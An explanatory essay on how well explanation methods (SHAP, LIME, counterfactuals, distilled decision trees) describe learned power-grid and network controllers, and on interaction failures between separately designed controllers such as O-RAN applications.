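*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) compares LIME and SHAP with occlusion, which blanks out part of the input and records how the output changes. The comparison uses 300 power supply disturbances and a network trained to classify them. One score measures how well each method's ranking of signal segments matches the network's actual sensitivity to losing them. LIME scored 0.05 and SHAP 0.03, while versions of occlusion scored 0.16 to 0.22. The test favours occlusion because both work by removing segments, and one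 version of occlusion used far more computation than LIME or SHAP. Even so, the scores near zero mean that the segments LIME and SHAP ranked highest were a poor guide to what the network depended on.

Gradient methods use the slope ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, which measures how much the output would change if input *i* changed slightly. The slope can be close to zero for a decisive input, for instance when a line is so overloaded that a little more current makes no difference to the output. Integrated gradients address this by adding up the slopes along a straight path from a reference state *x*′ to the current state *x*:

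(*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα.

*PowerGraph* (2024) tested gradient-based and other explanation methods on neural networks that predict whether an outage will cause a cascade and leave customers without power. The data came from simulations of three standard test grids and a model of the British grid. On the test grids, integrated gradients and a plain gradient method gave the most faithful explanations, meaning that the lines they picked out mattered most to the prediction. But none of those lines had tripped in the simulated cascades. The network may have relied on other signs of a dangerous state, in which case a faithful explanation would not show a dispatcher where the cascade would spread.

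Only one method, GSAT, did well on both counts. It identified the tripped lines with a balanced accuracy of 0.9 on the 24-bus grid and almost 0.8 on the British grid (chance is 0.5). No method identified them on the 39-bus and 118-bus grids, though there were only 154 and 11 cases to explain, respectively.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. One common method searches for an input *c* that minimises

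loss(*f*(*c*), *y*) + λ |*x* − *c*|

where *x* is the actual input, *y* is the output the user wanted, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes. In the instability example, a counterfactual would distinguish the two models, because relieving the line alone is enough only in the first.

Mohammadian, Van Boven and Baker (2025), in *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization*, used this method on grids of 30 and 300 buses. They trained a neural network to recognise "infeasible" patterns of demand, which the grid could not serve within its limits, then searched for changes in demand that would switch the network's classification to "feasible". They confirmed with a conventional solver that these changes made every infeasible test case feasible. On the 300-bus grid, the search took 41 milliseconds on average, compared with 234 milliseconds for an optimiser.

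However, the changes were larger than necessary, averaging 88.6 MW on the larger grid compared with 53.8 MW for the optimiser. The method also offers several solutions at once, so operators can avoid always cutting off the same district. In one case, the first option cut demand by about 4 MW and the second by about 30 MW. An operator who took the second as an explanation of what was wrong would greatly overestimate the problem.

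Conventional software needs such explanations too. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, Fritz and Bukhsh (2025) answer questions such as "Why was this generator not dispatched?" by finding the smallest change in demand that would have altered the optimal plan. The optimiser contains no neural network and its equations can be inspected, but its users still can't tell from them why a particular plant stayed off.

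### Explaining a policy that acts repeatedly

A controller trained by reinforcement learning may accept a worse voltage now to avoid a problem an hour later. Explaining the action by current readings omits that reason. Researchers have still applied SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the controller's output, to such controllers. *XRL-LLM* (2026) describes a 2022 study that used SHAP on an agent for emergency control of a transmission grid, a task in which an agent may disconnect customers to prevent a collapse. The study presented the shares as raw numbers and did not check them against a physical simulation.

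*XRL-LLM* explains the decisions of an agent that controls voltage on a simulated 33-bus distribution grid. The agent reads 33 voltages and the state of four devices, then chooses one of nine actions, such as switching a capacitor bank or moving a tap changer. SHAP identifies the three readings that most influenced the choice. A language model uses these readings and facts about the grid to write a short explanation for the operator.

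To test the SHAP rankings, the researchers adjusted the load at a highly ranked bus to bring its voltage closer to normal, recalculated the flows and ran the agent again. The agent changed its action in 66 percent of these tests overall, with the rate rising from 52 percent at light load to 81 percent at critical load. By this measure, the rankings did best when they mattered most. But adjusting the load at one bus also shifts the voltages at others, so a new action doesn't prove that the highly ranked reading caused the old one. The results would also be more informative alongside a test of how often the agent changes its action when the researchers adjust the load at a randomly chosen bus.

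The language model's text partly justifies the agent's decision, giving physical reasons based on the facts it received, whether or not anything in the agent corresponds to them. In one example, the text recommends the capacitor bank at bus 24 as a remedy for low voltage at bus 17, and the paper describes bus 24 as downstream of bus 17. In the standard layout of this test grid, the two buses are on separate branches, so the bank would do little to raise the voltage at bus 17. The texts averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality, compared with 2.46 for the raw SHAP numbers, but the judge was the same type of language model that wrote them, not a grid operator.

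In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that charge and discharge a building's battery. They rejected SHAP for these agents because they considered the shares it assigns to inputs unstable when decisions depend on a sequence of states. Instead, they removed one input at a time, retrained the agents and compared the profits to find out which inputs mattered. Without humidity, the best agent's profit fell from 568 to 32.5 euros, while another agent's rose from 223 to 342. Retraining produces a new controller each time, so these differences may reflect chance in training as much as humidity's role in the original controller.

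### Correlated measurements and conflicting methods

Many grid measurements move together, so it is unclear how much of a controller's output to attribute to each. Suppose two meters on the same line always give the same reading, and a controller's output equals the first meter's reading. The average reading is 80 and the current one is 110. If SHAP fills in each missing reading independently, it attributes the whole difference of 30 to the first meter and 0 to the second. If it fills in only values consistent with the known readings, it attributes 15 to each, because the second meter's reading also determines the first's.

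Both answers satisfy the Shapley formula. An operator who wants to know which faulty meter could mislead the controller needs the first answer. But to compute it, SHAP must run the controller on states where the meters disagree, which never happens on a healthy line. A real network's output for such unfamiliar states may mean very little.

Explanation methods also contradict one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found that they often gave different explanations. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84 percent had run into such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them. In the voltage-control study's comparison of methods, SHAP passed the recalculation test 65 percent of the time, LIME 53 percent and gradients 46 percent. Such a test can help an engineer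 choose a method, but a dispatcher with two conflicting explanations during a disturbance would not have time to run it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them, and treating explanations as one signal alongside other debugging and testing. This would spare operators some confusion, but explanations that agree can still be incomplete. SHAP and LIME could agree perfectly about the instability score and both leave out the interaction.

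A single explanation method can also give different results when the input barely changes. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) found that SHAP shares were highly sensitive to small input changes for an energy network but stable for fault-detection models.

### True of the model, wrong about the grid

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the original controller does. For SHAP, the same framework measures it as

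1 − (mean squared error of the sum of the shares) / (variance of the network's output).

The best possible value is 1, and exact Shapley values always reach it because they add up to the output by construction. Both models in the instability example would therefore score 1, even though the explanation hides the difference between them. The formula can help detect a poor estimate of the shares, but not whether the shares are useful.

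Surrogates can have much lower fidelity. Butt and colleagues fitted a decision tree to imitate their best battery agent, but the tree earned 29 euros in a test where the agent earned 568. The tree's rules therefore clearly leave out much of what made the agent profitable.

Even an explanation with perfect fidelity describes only the model, which may be wrong about the grid. The power-flow model LUMINA, for example, ignores the lines' electrical properties, so a SHAP explanation of its predictions would not have changed as the lines got longer and could not have revealed that line length was the problem.

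*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) tested how well SHAP and LIME recover the real relationships in 81 datasets. Both did well on average, but on some datasets LIME correctly identified whether a factor raises or lowers the outcome only about half the time, roughly as often as guessing would. The good average is therefore of little use to an operator who can't tell whether a given explanation is one of the unreliable ones.

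### Computing time and reading time

Computing an explanation often takes seconds or less. The voltage-control study used 80 samples and 15 typical background states per explanation, or about 1,200 runs of a small network if each sample uses every state. The most demanding method in the disturbance study needed 7,400 runs, which would take about seven seconds at an assumed one millisecond per run. That is fast enough when a line is overloaded and operators have minutes to respond.

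Reading and checking an explanation take longer. The texts in the voltage-control study averaged 61 words, which take about 15 seconds to read. If the operator also has to check whether the explanation is faithful, whether another method gives a similar explanation and whether the sensor readings are correct, this could take as long as an ordinary diagnosis. An explanation shortens *t*(diagnose) only if it saves more time than the operator spends reading and checking it.

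### Finding errors during development

Developers have weeks to investigate an explanation and a simulator to test it. Hamilton and Papadopoulos suggest comparing the important variables with established engineering principles. For example, if a stability model depended heavily on the day of the month, a developer would suspect that it had learned a coincidence in the data.

In the battery study, humidity is among the main factors in the tree that imitates the best agent, although it doesn't directly affect the electricity price or the battery's charge. Humidity may have served as a stand-in for sunshine or the time of day. The measurements ran only from late June to late September, so that relationship could fail in winter. Butt and colleagues say their explanations can help debug such systems, but they did not test this claim. Still, the tree gives a developer a specific reason to test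 the agent on winter data, which is useful even if the explanation turns out to be wrong.

Without an explanation of a controller's decision, operators could still have the raw measurements, a warning that a sensor's reading differs from its neighbour's, or a simulation of what happens if they reverse the action. A mistaken explanation could draw their attention away from all of these, as the idea of leftover heat drew attention away from the leak at Three Mile Island. Defenders sometimes add that operators would otherwise have no explanation, which is a fair point about a controller whose inputs and actions nobody displays.

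## Controllers that can be read: trees, rules and distilled policies

Engineers could avoid mistaken explanations of a controller's decisions by using a controller whose rule people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they should do so wherever a wrong decision could cause serious harm.

Rudin points out that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model, which would make the original unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it matches the model in 90 percent of cases, a user who can't tell which cases are in the other 10 percent has little reason to trust it. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while using different inputs. Rudin's example is software that predicts from age and criminal record whether a released prisoner will be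 arrested again. Both correlate with race, so an explanatory model could reproduce most of the predictions using race, and a judge might wrongly conclude that the software uses race. Engineers who rely on explanations also have two models to debug when something goes wrong.

Many researchers accept these drawbacks because they believe complex models are more accurate, but Rudin calls this supposed trade-off a myth, particularly for data made up of meaningful measurements. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models they found were simple.

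Line flows, voltages and switch positions are meaningful measurements too, so some of this argument should apply to grid control. But unlike a model that predicts cable failures, a controller helps determine the next state it has to handle, so a small mistake can lead it into states where it makes larger ones. The New York project therefore doesn't show whether a readable controller would perform as well as a neural one.

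### Performance and size

The most common readable controller is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether line 4 is above 90 percent of its limit. Each path ends in a leaf that specifies an action, so each path is one if-then rule. The usual reply to Rudin is that a tree will either perform worse than a neural network or need so many leaves that nobody can read it.

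Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tested both possibilities in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* by training trees to imitate neural networks, a method called distillation.

| Simulated task | Leaves in the tree | Score compared with the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart | 2 | Equal |
| Simplified version of the video game Pong | 16 | Equal |
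| Atari Pong | 385 | Equal |
| Making a two-legged robot run | 4,879 | 4 percent lower |

Nobody will read 4,879 rules, and even much smaller models can be hard to follow. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) found it largely impossible to understand a 450-leaf tree they had extracted from a network attack detector. They made it manageable by keeping only its top three branches, but a tree pruned this way may lack the rule that matters in a rare emergency. They consider it generally impractical to replace neural networks with readable models in their field, because people would have to work out by hand which traffic patterns matter.

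A tree's size is less of an obstacle when a dispatcher wants to check one action, because they only have to read the path that led to it. Even in a tree with hundreds of leaves, every path may have fewer than 20 questions. Reading the path explains what the controller just did, but doesn't help the dispatcher predict what it will do in other states.

A distilled tree also performs poorly if no tree can approximate the network well, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes. Engineers can instead train a tree directly, without a network to copy, but Meng, Wang and colleagues think this rarely performs as well (*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, 2019). In Bastani's pole-balancing task, an older direct method scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, while the distilled tree scored 200. But Vos and Verwer report that their newer direct method is competitive with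 imitation (*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A large comparison, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), found that more readable policies sometimes performed better and that no one type offered the best compromise on every task, so engineers have to measure how readability affects performance for each controller.

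### How VIPER builds a tree

Most work on distilling controllers builds on VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues introduced. It repeats four steps.

1. The neural network, called the teacher, runs the simulated system while the algorithm records each state and the teacher's action.
2. The algorithm draws a training set from these records, choosing a state more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
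3. It fits a decision tree, called the student, to the training set.
4. The student runs the system. The teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action it would have taken, and the algorithm adds these records to the earlier ones before returning to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the algorithm keeps the tree that performed best. The student has to run the system because its mistakes lead to states the teacher would never have reached. A tree trained only on the teacher's states would have no examples of how to recover from them.

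The weight of a state *s* in step 2 is

*V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward if the controller takes action *a* and then follows the teacher, and *V*(*s*) is the total if it follows the teacher from the start. The minimum is over all possible actions, so the weight is the cost of the worst mistake.

Suppose the records contain 1,000 quiet states of a grid and 20 in which a line is close to its limit. In a quiet state, doing nothing is worth 100 and switching a line is worth 99, so the weight is 1. In a stressed state, switching is worth 90 and doing nothing is worth 10, so the weight is 80. A tree that always did nothing would agree with the teacher in 98 percent of the recorded states, yet fail in every one that mattered. After weighting, the stressed states make up

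(20 × 80) / (20 × 80 + 1,000 × 1) ≈ 62 percent

of the training set, and the tree can no longer ignore them.

Weighting also keeps trees small, because they don't need leaves for unimportant differences. To play Atari Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree about a tenth the size of one from DAGGER, an earlier algorithm without the weights. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. The weights depend on the teacher's own estimates of future reward. If the teacher underestimates a danger, VIPER will give the dangerous states too little weight.

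### A tree for a 14-bus grid

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a controller for a small simulated grid in Grid2Op with 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. The controller has 219 available actions and relieves overloaded lines by changing how equipment connects inside the substations.

The teacher was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained for 200,000 steps. Dmitruka and Freivalds used a simpler procedure than VIPER. They ran the teacher, kept only the states in which at least one line was above 85 percent of its limit, and sampled three of the teacher's actions for each state. They limited the tree to 100 leaves, and its longest path has 18 questions. In test states, the tree's action matched the network's top-ranked action 78.3 percent of the time and was among the network's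 top three 99.9 percent of the time.

They then ran the controllers on 100 new episodes, each lasting up to three simulated weeks, or 6,048 steps.

| Controller | Episodes completed | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 3 | 1,584 |
| Neural network | 37 | 3,884 |
| Decision tree | 59 | 4,728 |
| Random forest (100 larger trees combined) | 59 | 4,728 |

The single tree, with 199 nodes, was the most readable controller in this experiment and performed as well as any other, including the random forest, which has 190,628 nodes.

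The tree may have outperformed the network that taught it because the network was only partly trained. The network's estimates of future reward explained only about 15 percent of the variation, and it still spread its choices over several actions. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree gained by always choosing the same action in the same state. Testing the network with its preferred action every time would have shown how much of the tree's lead came from this consistency. A better-trained network might also have beaten the tree.

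The task may be easier than it sounds with 219 possible actions. In stressed states the network used 149 of them, but the two that rearrange substations 8 and 3 were by far the most common. A single branch near the top of the tree sends 89.6 percent of the samples to the action for substation 8. A rule that always chose this action might often agree with the network, which makes 78.3 percent agreement less impressive.

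In one episode that it completed, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120 percent of its limit. The simulator allows temporary overloads, but on a real grid this would reduce the safety margin. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend adding limits on the tree's actions, checks against equipment failures and a fallback for unfamiliar states.

They also measured how much each controller relied on each input. The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, and the tree mainly on how equipment was connected inside the substations. Operators think about switching in terms of connections, so they may find the tree easier to check. But its rules may fail if the same connections occur with different power flows.

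The tree's first split depends on which of two conductors in a substation a certain piece of equipment is connected to. No engineer chose this split, so there is nobody to ask whether it still suits the grid, just as when the engineer who chose a relay setting has retired.

### Replacing the network or explaining it

If the tree replaces the network, it is an exact account of the running controller. Its 78.3 percent agreement with the network no longer matters to operators, because the network is no longer in use. When the controller rearranges substation 8, a dispatcher can follow one path through the tree and see every condition that led to the action. An engineer can change one of those conditions and work out exactly which states the change affects.

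Alternatively, the network could stay in charge while the control room displays the tree as an explanation. In the test states, all of them stressed, the tree's action would differ from the network's preferred one more than a fifth of the time, but the dispatcher could see the disagreement. The tree may be more misleading when the two agree, because it would show the substation's connections as the reason for an action when the network had reacted to the load on a line. If a faulty meter had exaggerated that load, the tree would lead the dispatcher to look at the connections instead of the meter.

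Even perfect agreement doesn't rule this out. Jacobs and colleagues examined a neural network that used 784 bytes from each session to classify whether internet traffic came from a virtual private network (VPN). Their tool, Trustee, extracted a decision tree that reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test data using three questions about three bytes near the start of the recordings. Most VPN recordings lacked a header that the others had, so the same positions held unrelated information in the two groups. The network appeared to have learned a quirk of the recordings unrelated to VPNs.

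To check, Jacobs and colleagues altered those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble the other traffic. If the network had followed the tree's rule, it would have misclassified all the VPN samples, but its accuracy did not change. When they altered the first 128 bytes, the network did about as well as a coin toss. The tree had revealed the right kind of flaw, but an operator who took it literally would have been wrong about which bytes the network depended on.

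### Reading controllers for video and traffic

Meng and colleagues' tool, Metis, used VIPER's method to turn the learned video-streaming policy Pensieve into a tree. The unpruned tree had up to 1,000 leaves, and cutting it to 200 reduced the viewing-quality score by less than 0.6 percent. The questions at the top of the tree were about the picture quality chosen for the previous few seconds of video, which existing rules did not use in this way. Meng and colleagues connected this input directly to the network's last layer, and the retrained network scored 5.1 percent higher on average.

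They also found that Pensieve almost never chose two of its six quality levels. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice was always the level that needed 2,850. Pensieve chose it 0.4 percent of the time and otherwise alternated between 1,850 and 4,300. The tree copied this fault. Counting Pensieve's choices would have revealed it without a tree, and an earlier study had already reported it.

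The tree made the fault easier to correct. Meng and colleagues gave the neglected levels more weight in the training data and fitted a new tree, which scored about 1 percent higher than the original network. Fitting a tree took less than 40 seconds. Retraining the network could have taken days and might not have removed the fault.

For traffic signals, researchers often use formulas instead of trees. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, distil neural controllers into a formula that scores each possible green phase:

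score = *f*(traffic conditions) + β

The phase with the highest score turns green. The function *f* is the same at every intersection, while each phase at each intersection has its own constant β. A language model proposes versions of *f*, and an automated review sends back those that break basic principles of traffic control, such as by giving a phase a lower score when more traffic is waiting. The method then adjusts β so that the formula's choices match the neural controller's as often as possible. Formulas tailored to each road network and traffic pattern gave shorter average travel times than most of the neural controllers they were fitted to.

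An engineer can find a wrong sign in such a formula by reading it. The engineer should also check the constants, because the method sets β after the review of *f*. Suppose *f* is the number of waiting vehicles and β is 20 for the main road and 0 for a side street. At night, with the main road empty, 19 vehicles could wait on the side street indefinitely unless another rule limited the wait. An engineer who knew the intersection would probably question the 20, even though each part of the formula looks reasonable.

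Readable signal controllers can be built without training them to imitate a neural network. *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (2019) describes one that reduced delays by up to 30 percent compared with common actuated signals. Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *SymLight*, search for formulas directly and report excellent performance. Xie and colleagues object that searching from scratch requires a great deal of simulation, but a city might find that worthwhile for a controller that may run for years.

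### Two readable trees on one grid

People can read a controller without having worked out what it will do alongside another. Suppose lines X and Y bring power into the same city, each can carry 100 MW, and a different company controls each line. Company X's controller is a tree with one test. If line X carries more than 90 MW, the controller moves 30 MW to line Y, and otherwise it does nothing. Company Y's tree has the same rule for line Y and moves the power to line X.

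Line X is carrying 95 MW and line Y 65 MW when controller X acts, which leaves 65 MW on X and 95 MW on Y. Controller Y then acts and restores the original flows. The two controllers will keep switching until someone intervenes or the equipment wears out. Either controller alone would have acted at most once and left both lines within their limits.

The loop needs more than 90 MW on one line and more than 60 MW on the other, so it can occur only when the city draws more than 150 MW. Neither 60 nor 150 appears in either tree. Someone who had read both trees completely would still have to think of combining them. Such joint instability is also harder to analyze mathematically with realistic controllers. Two trees with 100 leaves each have up to 10,000 combinations of leaves at every step. The schemes at San Onofre and El Centro interacted in a similarly unforeseen way in 2011.

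Even a single tree can have faults that people miss when they read it. Bastani's 16-leaf tree for simplified Pong scored perfectly in its tests, but a verification program showed that the paddle could oscillate and miss if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that case, so distillation had introduced the fault. Once the researchers knew about the fault, they could identify the bad rule, add one question at the top of the tree and prove that the new version never loses. Each verification took less than five seconds.

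Proofs like this are much harder for neural networks. Bastani and colleagues also calculated how far the measurements could change before a controller for Atari Pong chose a different action. The calculation took less than 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a neural network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four of the five states and had not finished after an hour in the fifth.

A more recent method, *VESPA* (2026), checks a tree by taking a range of possible states, splitting it wherever the tree's action changes, and calculating where each piece goes next. It repeats this for a set number of steps. Engineers could in principle do the same with two trees, splitting the range wherever either action changes, and would find the loop between X and Y within two steps. Readable controllers make this analysis easier, but engineers would still have to decide to do it, and they would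 need both companies' trees and a model of the grid. The number of pieces could also grow very quickly with larger trees.

Trees that control different traffic signals can work badly together. In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) distil a separate tree for each signal in a network, including a corridor of seven intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. An earlier method that trained such trees independently lost performance because it did not coordinate them. *MAVIPER* (2022) trains them jointly, which takes far more computing. Chen and colleagues instead weight each state by how much the worst combination of actions would harm the whole group, then fit the trees separately.

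This coordinates the signals through the training data, but each finished tree still uses only its own intersection's observations. A traffic engineer could read all seven trees without learning how they depend on one another. If the city changed one tree, nothing in the other six would show that they might need changing too.

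## Interactions between controllers that each work as designed

The two controllers that kept moving power between lines X and Y both followed their rules exactly, so an engineer inspecting either one would have found nothing to repair. An interaction failure arises from the joint behaviour of components that each work as designed. It is easy to confuse with other kinds of failure that need different remedies.

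| Kind of failure | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | A relief valve sticks open | Repairing the valve |
| Common cause | A heatwave makes several lines sag at once | Protecting each line against heat |
| Conflict of goals | One controller has to save energy and another has to maximise capacity | Deciding which goal matters more |
| Interaction failure | Controllers X and Y keep moving the same 30 MW | Changing how the controllers work together |

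In an interaction failure, one component's normal behaviour causes trouble for another. This differs from a common-cause failure, in which a single cause can damage several components that have no effect on one another. It also differs from a conflict of goals, in which no solution satisfies every controller. Lines X and Y did have a solution, since each could have carried 80 MW, below both controllers' threshold of 90 MW. The controllers never reached that state because they moved power in blocks of 30 MW.

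Accidents often combine several kinds of failure. At Three Mile Island, the stuck valve was a component fault, but the misleading water level came from an interaction between parts that worked normally.

### Two voltage controllers

Suppose two controllers each regulate the voltage at one substation, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the voltage errors, in percent above target. At each step, each controller moves its substation's voltage by 1.2 times the error, in the opposite direction. The substations are close together, so each adjustment also moves the other substation's voltage by 0.8 times as much.

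If only the first controller is running, its next error is

*e*₁ − 1.2*e*₁ = −0.2*e*₁.

An error of 1 percent becomes −0.2, then 0.04. The controller overshoots a little each time, but the error shrinks to a fifth at every step, so an engineer who tested it alone would probably approve it. When both controllers act at the same moment, each voltage also moves by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 times the other's error:

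new *e*₁ = −0.2*e*₁ − 0.96*e*₂

new *e*₂ = −0.96*e*₁ − 0.2*e*₂

If both voltages start 1 percent too high, both errors become −1.16 percent, then 1.35 percent, then −1.56 percent. They grow in size by 16 percent per step and reach 4.4 percent after ten steps. At one step a minute, operators would have 11 minutes to work out the cause before the voltages left a permitted range of ±5 percent.

A test of the pair could easily miss this, because if one voltage starts 1 percent too high and the other 1 percent too low, the errors shrink by 24 percent per step.

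Explanations of the individual controllers would be true and reassuring. After five steps, for example, the first voltage is 2.1 percent too low, and its controller raises it by 2.5 percent. An explanation would correctly give the low voltage as the reason but omit that the neighbouring controller was doing the same thing, which raised the first voltage by another 2 percent and left it 2.4 percent too high.

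This failure needs no neural network, since each controller's rule fits in one line. If both controllers correct *k* times their error and the coupling between the substations is *c*, each step multiplies a shared error by

1 − *k*(1 + *c*).

A single controller is stable for any *k* between 0 and 2. With a coupling of 0.8, the pair is stable only if *k* is below 2/1.8, or about 1.11. That limit depends on the lines between the substations, so nobody could find it by reading the controllers' rules alone.

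Timing also matters. If the controllers take turns, with the second measuring its voltage after the first has acted, both errors fall below 0.001 percent within ten rounds. The controllers follow the same rules whether or not they take turns, and an explanation of each action would give the same reasons.

In a learned policy, the number *k*, called the gain, can vary with the state of the grid, and nobody has written it down. If both policies have a gain of 1.0 at ordinary load and 1.2 at heavy load, then at each step a shared error would shrink by 20 percent on most days but grow by 16 percent on a hot evening. Engineers can estimate the gain in any one state by slightly changing the voltage reading in a copy of the network and seeing how much the action changes, but they would have to repeat this across the states the grid might enter. A conventional controller's gain can vary too, but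 its engineers have a record of how it varies.

### Conflicts in open radio networks

In an open radio access network, a mobile operator can combine base-station equipment and control software from different suppliers. Small applications called xApps adjust the network every 10 milliseconds to one second, and others called rApps act more slowly. One application might spread users evenly across cells while another switches cells off to save energy. Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZODIAC* that suppliers usually design, train and test these applications separately, so nobody knows how they will behave together until they run.

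The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the specifications, distinguishes three types of conflict. In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter, such as the share of radio capacity that a group of users receives. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect the same result. For instance, one may change capacity and the other transmit power, both of which affect download speed. The two voltage controllers would have an indirect conflict.

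Implicit conflicts are less obvious, and researchers' definitions of them vary. Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, use the term when nobody can observe how the parameters depend on one another. In Fang's experiments, each application satisfies a limit on its own, but together they violate it. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) calls the official definitions unclear, especially on the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts. Under PACIFISTA's definition, an implicit conflict would become an indirect one as soon as engineers discovered the dependency. Implicit conflicts in this sense come closest to the unforeseen interactions that worried Perrow.

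### How engineers detect conflicts

Direct conflicts are the easiest to find. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers can compare lists of the parameters each application controls. Software can also check commands while the network is running. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) describes a system that compares each new command with the settings it has already allowed, then gives one application priority and rejects the others' settings.

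PACIFISTA checks applications for conflicts before an operator installs them. It runs each one alone in a test network and records its settings and their results. A graph shows which parameters affect which measures of performance, and a score from 0 to 1 shows how far the applications' records differ. In tests with simple applications, a score of 0.21 corresponded to a 16 percent loss of download speed for one group of users, and 0.59 to a loss of 32 percent. An operator can set the highest score it will tolerate.

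The score compares what the applications do separately, so it can miss problems that arise only when they run together. If the two voltage controllers were each recorded running alone, the records would show each one bringing its voltage back to target. Comparing those records would not reveal that the errors grow when both controllers run together.

Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, use the same kind of records to predict how the network will perform under a direct conflict. They weight each application's record by how often it acts. If one application acts every 0.1 seconds and another every 5 seconds, the faster one gets a weight of

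10 / (10 + 0.2) ≈ 98 percent.

This works only if neither application's decisions depend much on what the other does. The voltage controllers don't meet that condition, because each reacts to a voltage that the other has just changed.

Fang and colleagues proved a more general limit on what separate tests can reveal. They write the next state of the network as

*f*₀ + *f*_A + *f*_B + *f*_AB + noise

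where *f*₀ is what the network would do anyway, *f*_A and *f*_B are the effects of each application alone, and *f*_AB is any effect that appears only when both act. Records of each application running alone contain no information about *f*_AB, however long engineers collect them.

The voltage example is an easier case, because the effects of the two actions add together and *f*_AB is zero. Engineers who recorded both voltages while each controller ran alone could work out the coupling of 0.8 and predict the growing errors. Recordings of each application running alone would not let them predict an overload that occurs only if one application sends a cell more users while another reduces its power.

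### Experiments with learned applications

Fang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train pairs of applications, each on its own, in a simulated network with three base stations and five users. In their example of an implicit conflict, one application assigned users to stations and the other set the transmit power. Each had learned to keep total power within a budget. When they ran together, each put the other into conditions it had not trained for. One could steer users towards a station, and the other would raise that station's power, taking the total over the budget.

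ZODIAC searches for such conditions using only records of each application running alone. It learns models of the applications and the network, then looks for starting states and user movements that should produce a severe conflict, while avoiding states where its models are uncertain. Full simulations confirmed conflicts in 93 to 100 percent of the ten conditions it ranked highest, depending on the type of conflict. Among the top fifty, the share fell to 38 to 52 percent. A simpler search method did almost as well on the top ten. Random search succeeded about 10 percent of the time, but Fang and colleagues had tuned the experiment to produce roughly that rate, so this figure does not indicate how common conflicts are in real networks.

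Engineers can use ZODIAC to identify which conditions to test before they install two applications. Separate records still don't show the applications' joint effect, so ZODIAC's guarantees assume that this effect stays below a known bound.

In *PACIFISTA*, three learned applications that were trained for the same goal but controlled different parameters generally had low conflict scores. Download speed fell by about half in another of the paper's tests, but that test used two simple applications that drew their settings at random around different averages. One represented energy saving and the other maximum speed, so the result was mostly a conflict of goals and is little evidence about learned controllers.

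In *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*, Ko, Jeong and Hong (2026) describe a clearer interaction failure, which they had analysed in earlier work. A load-balancing rule moves users out of a cell until so few remain that an energy-saving rule switches it off. The neighbouring cell is then overloaded, and the rules keep alternating between the two states, even though a balanced setting would serve everyone. Ko and colleagues also showed that service can differ after a cell switches off even when the readings beforehand were identical, so an operator with only those readings could not tell which outcome to expect.

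They then trained neural networks for both tasks. With their earlier method, replacing the load-balancing application with another could make service worse than the permitted level. The new method therefore gives the energy-saving application an extra input λ, which sets how heavily it weighs poor service against energy use. While the network is running, software updates this number:

new λ = λ × exp(α (*V* − *V*\*) / *V*\*)

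where *V* is the measured share of users with poor service, *V*\* is the target and α sets the speed of adjustment. With α at 0.5, poor service for 10 percent of users against a target of 5 percent raises λ by 65 percent. In simulations with seven cells and 100 users, all 20 pairs of applications that had trained apart under the same load came within half a percentage point of the target, without retraining.

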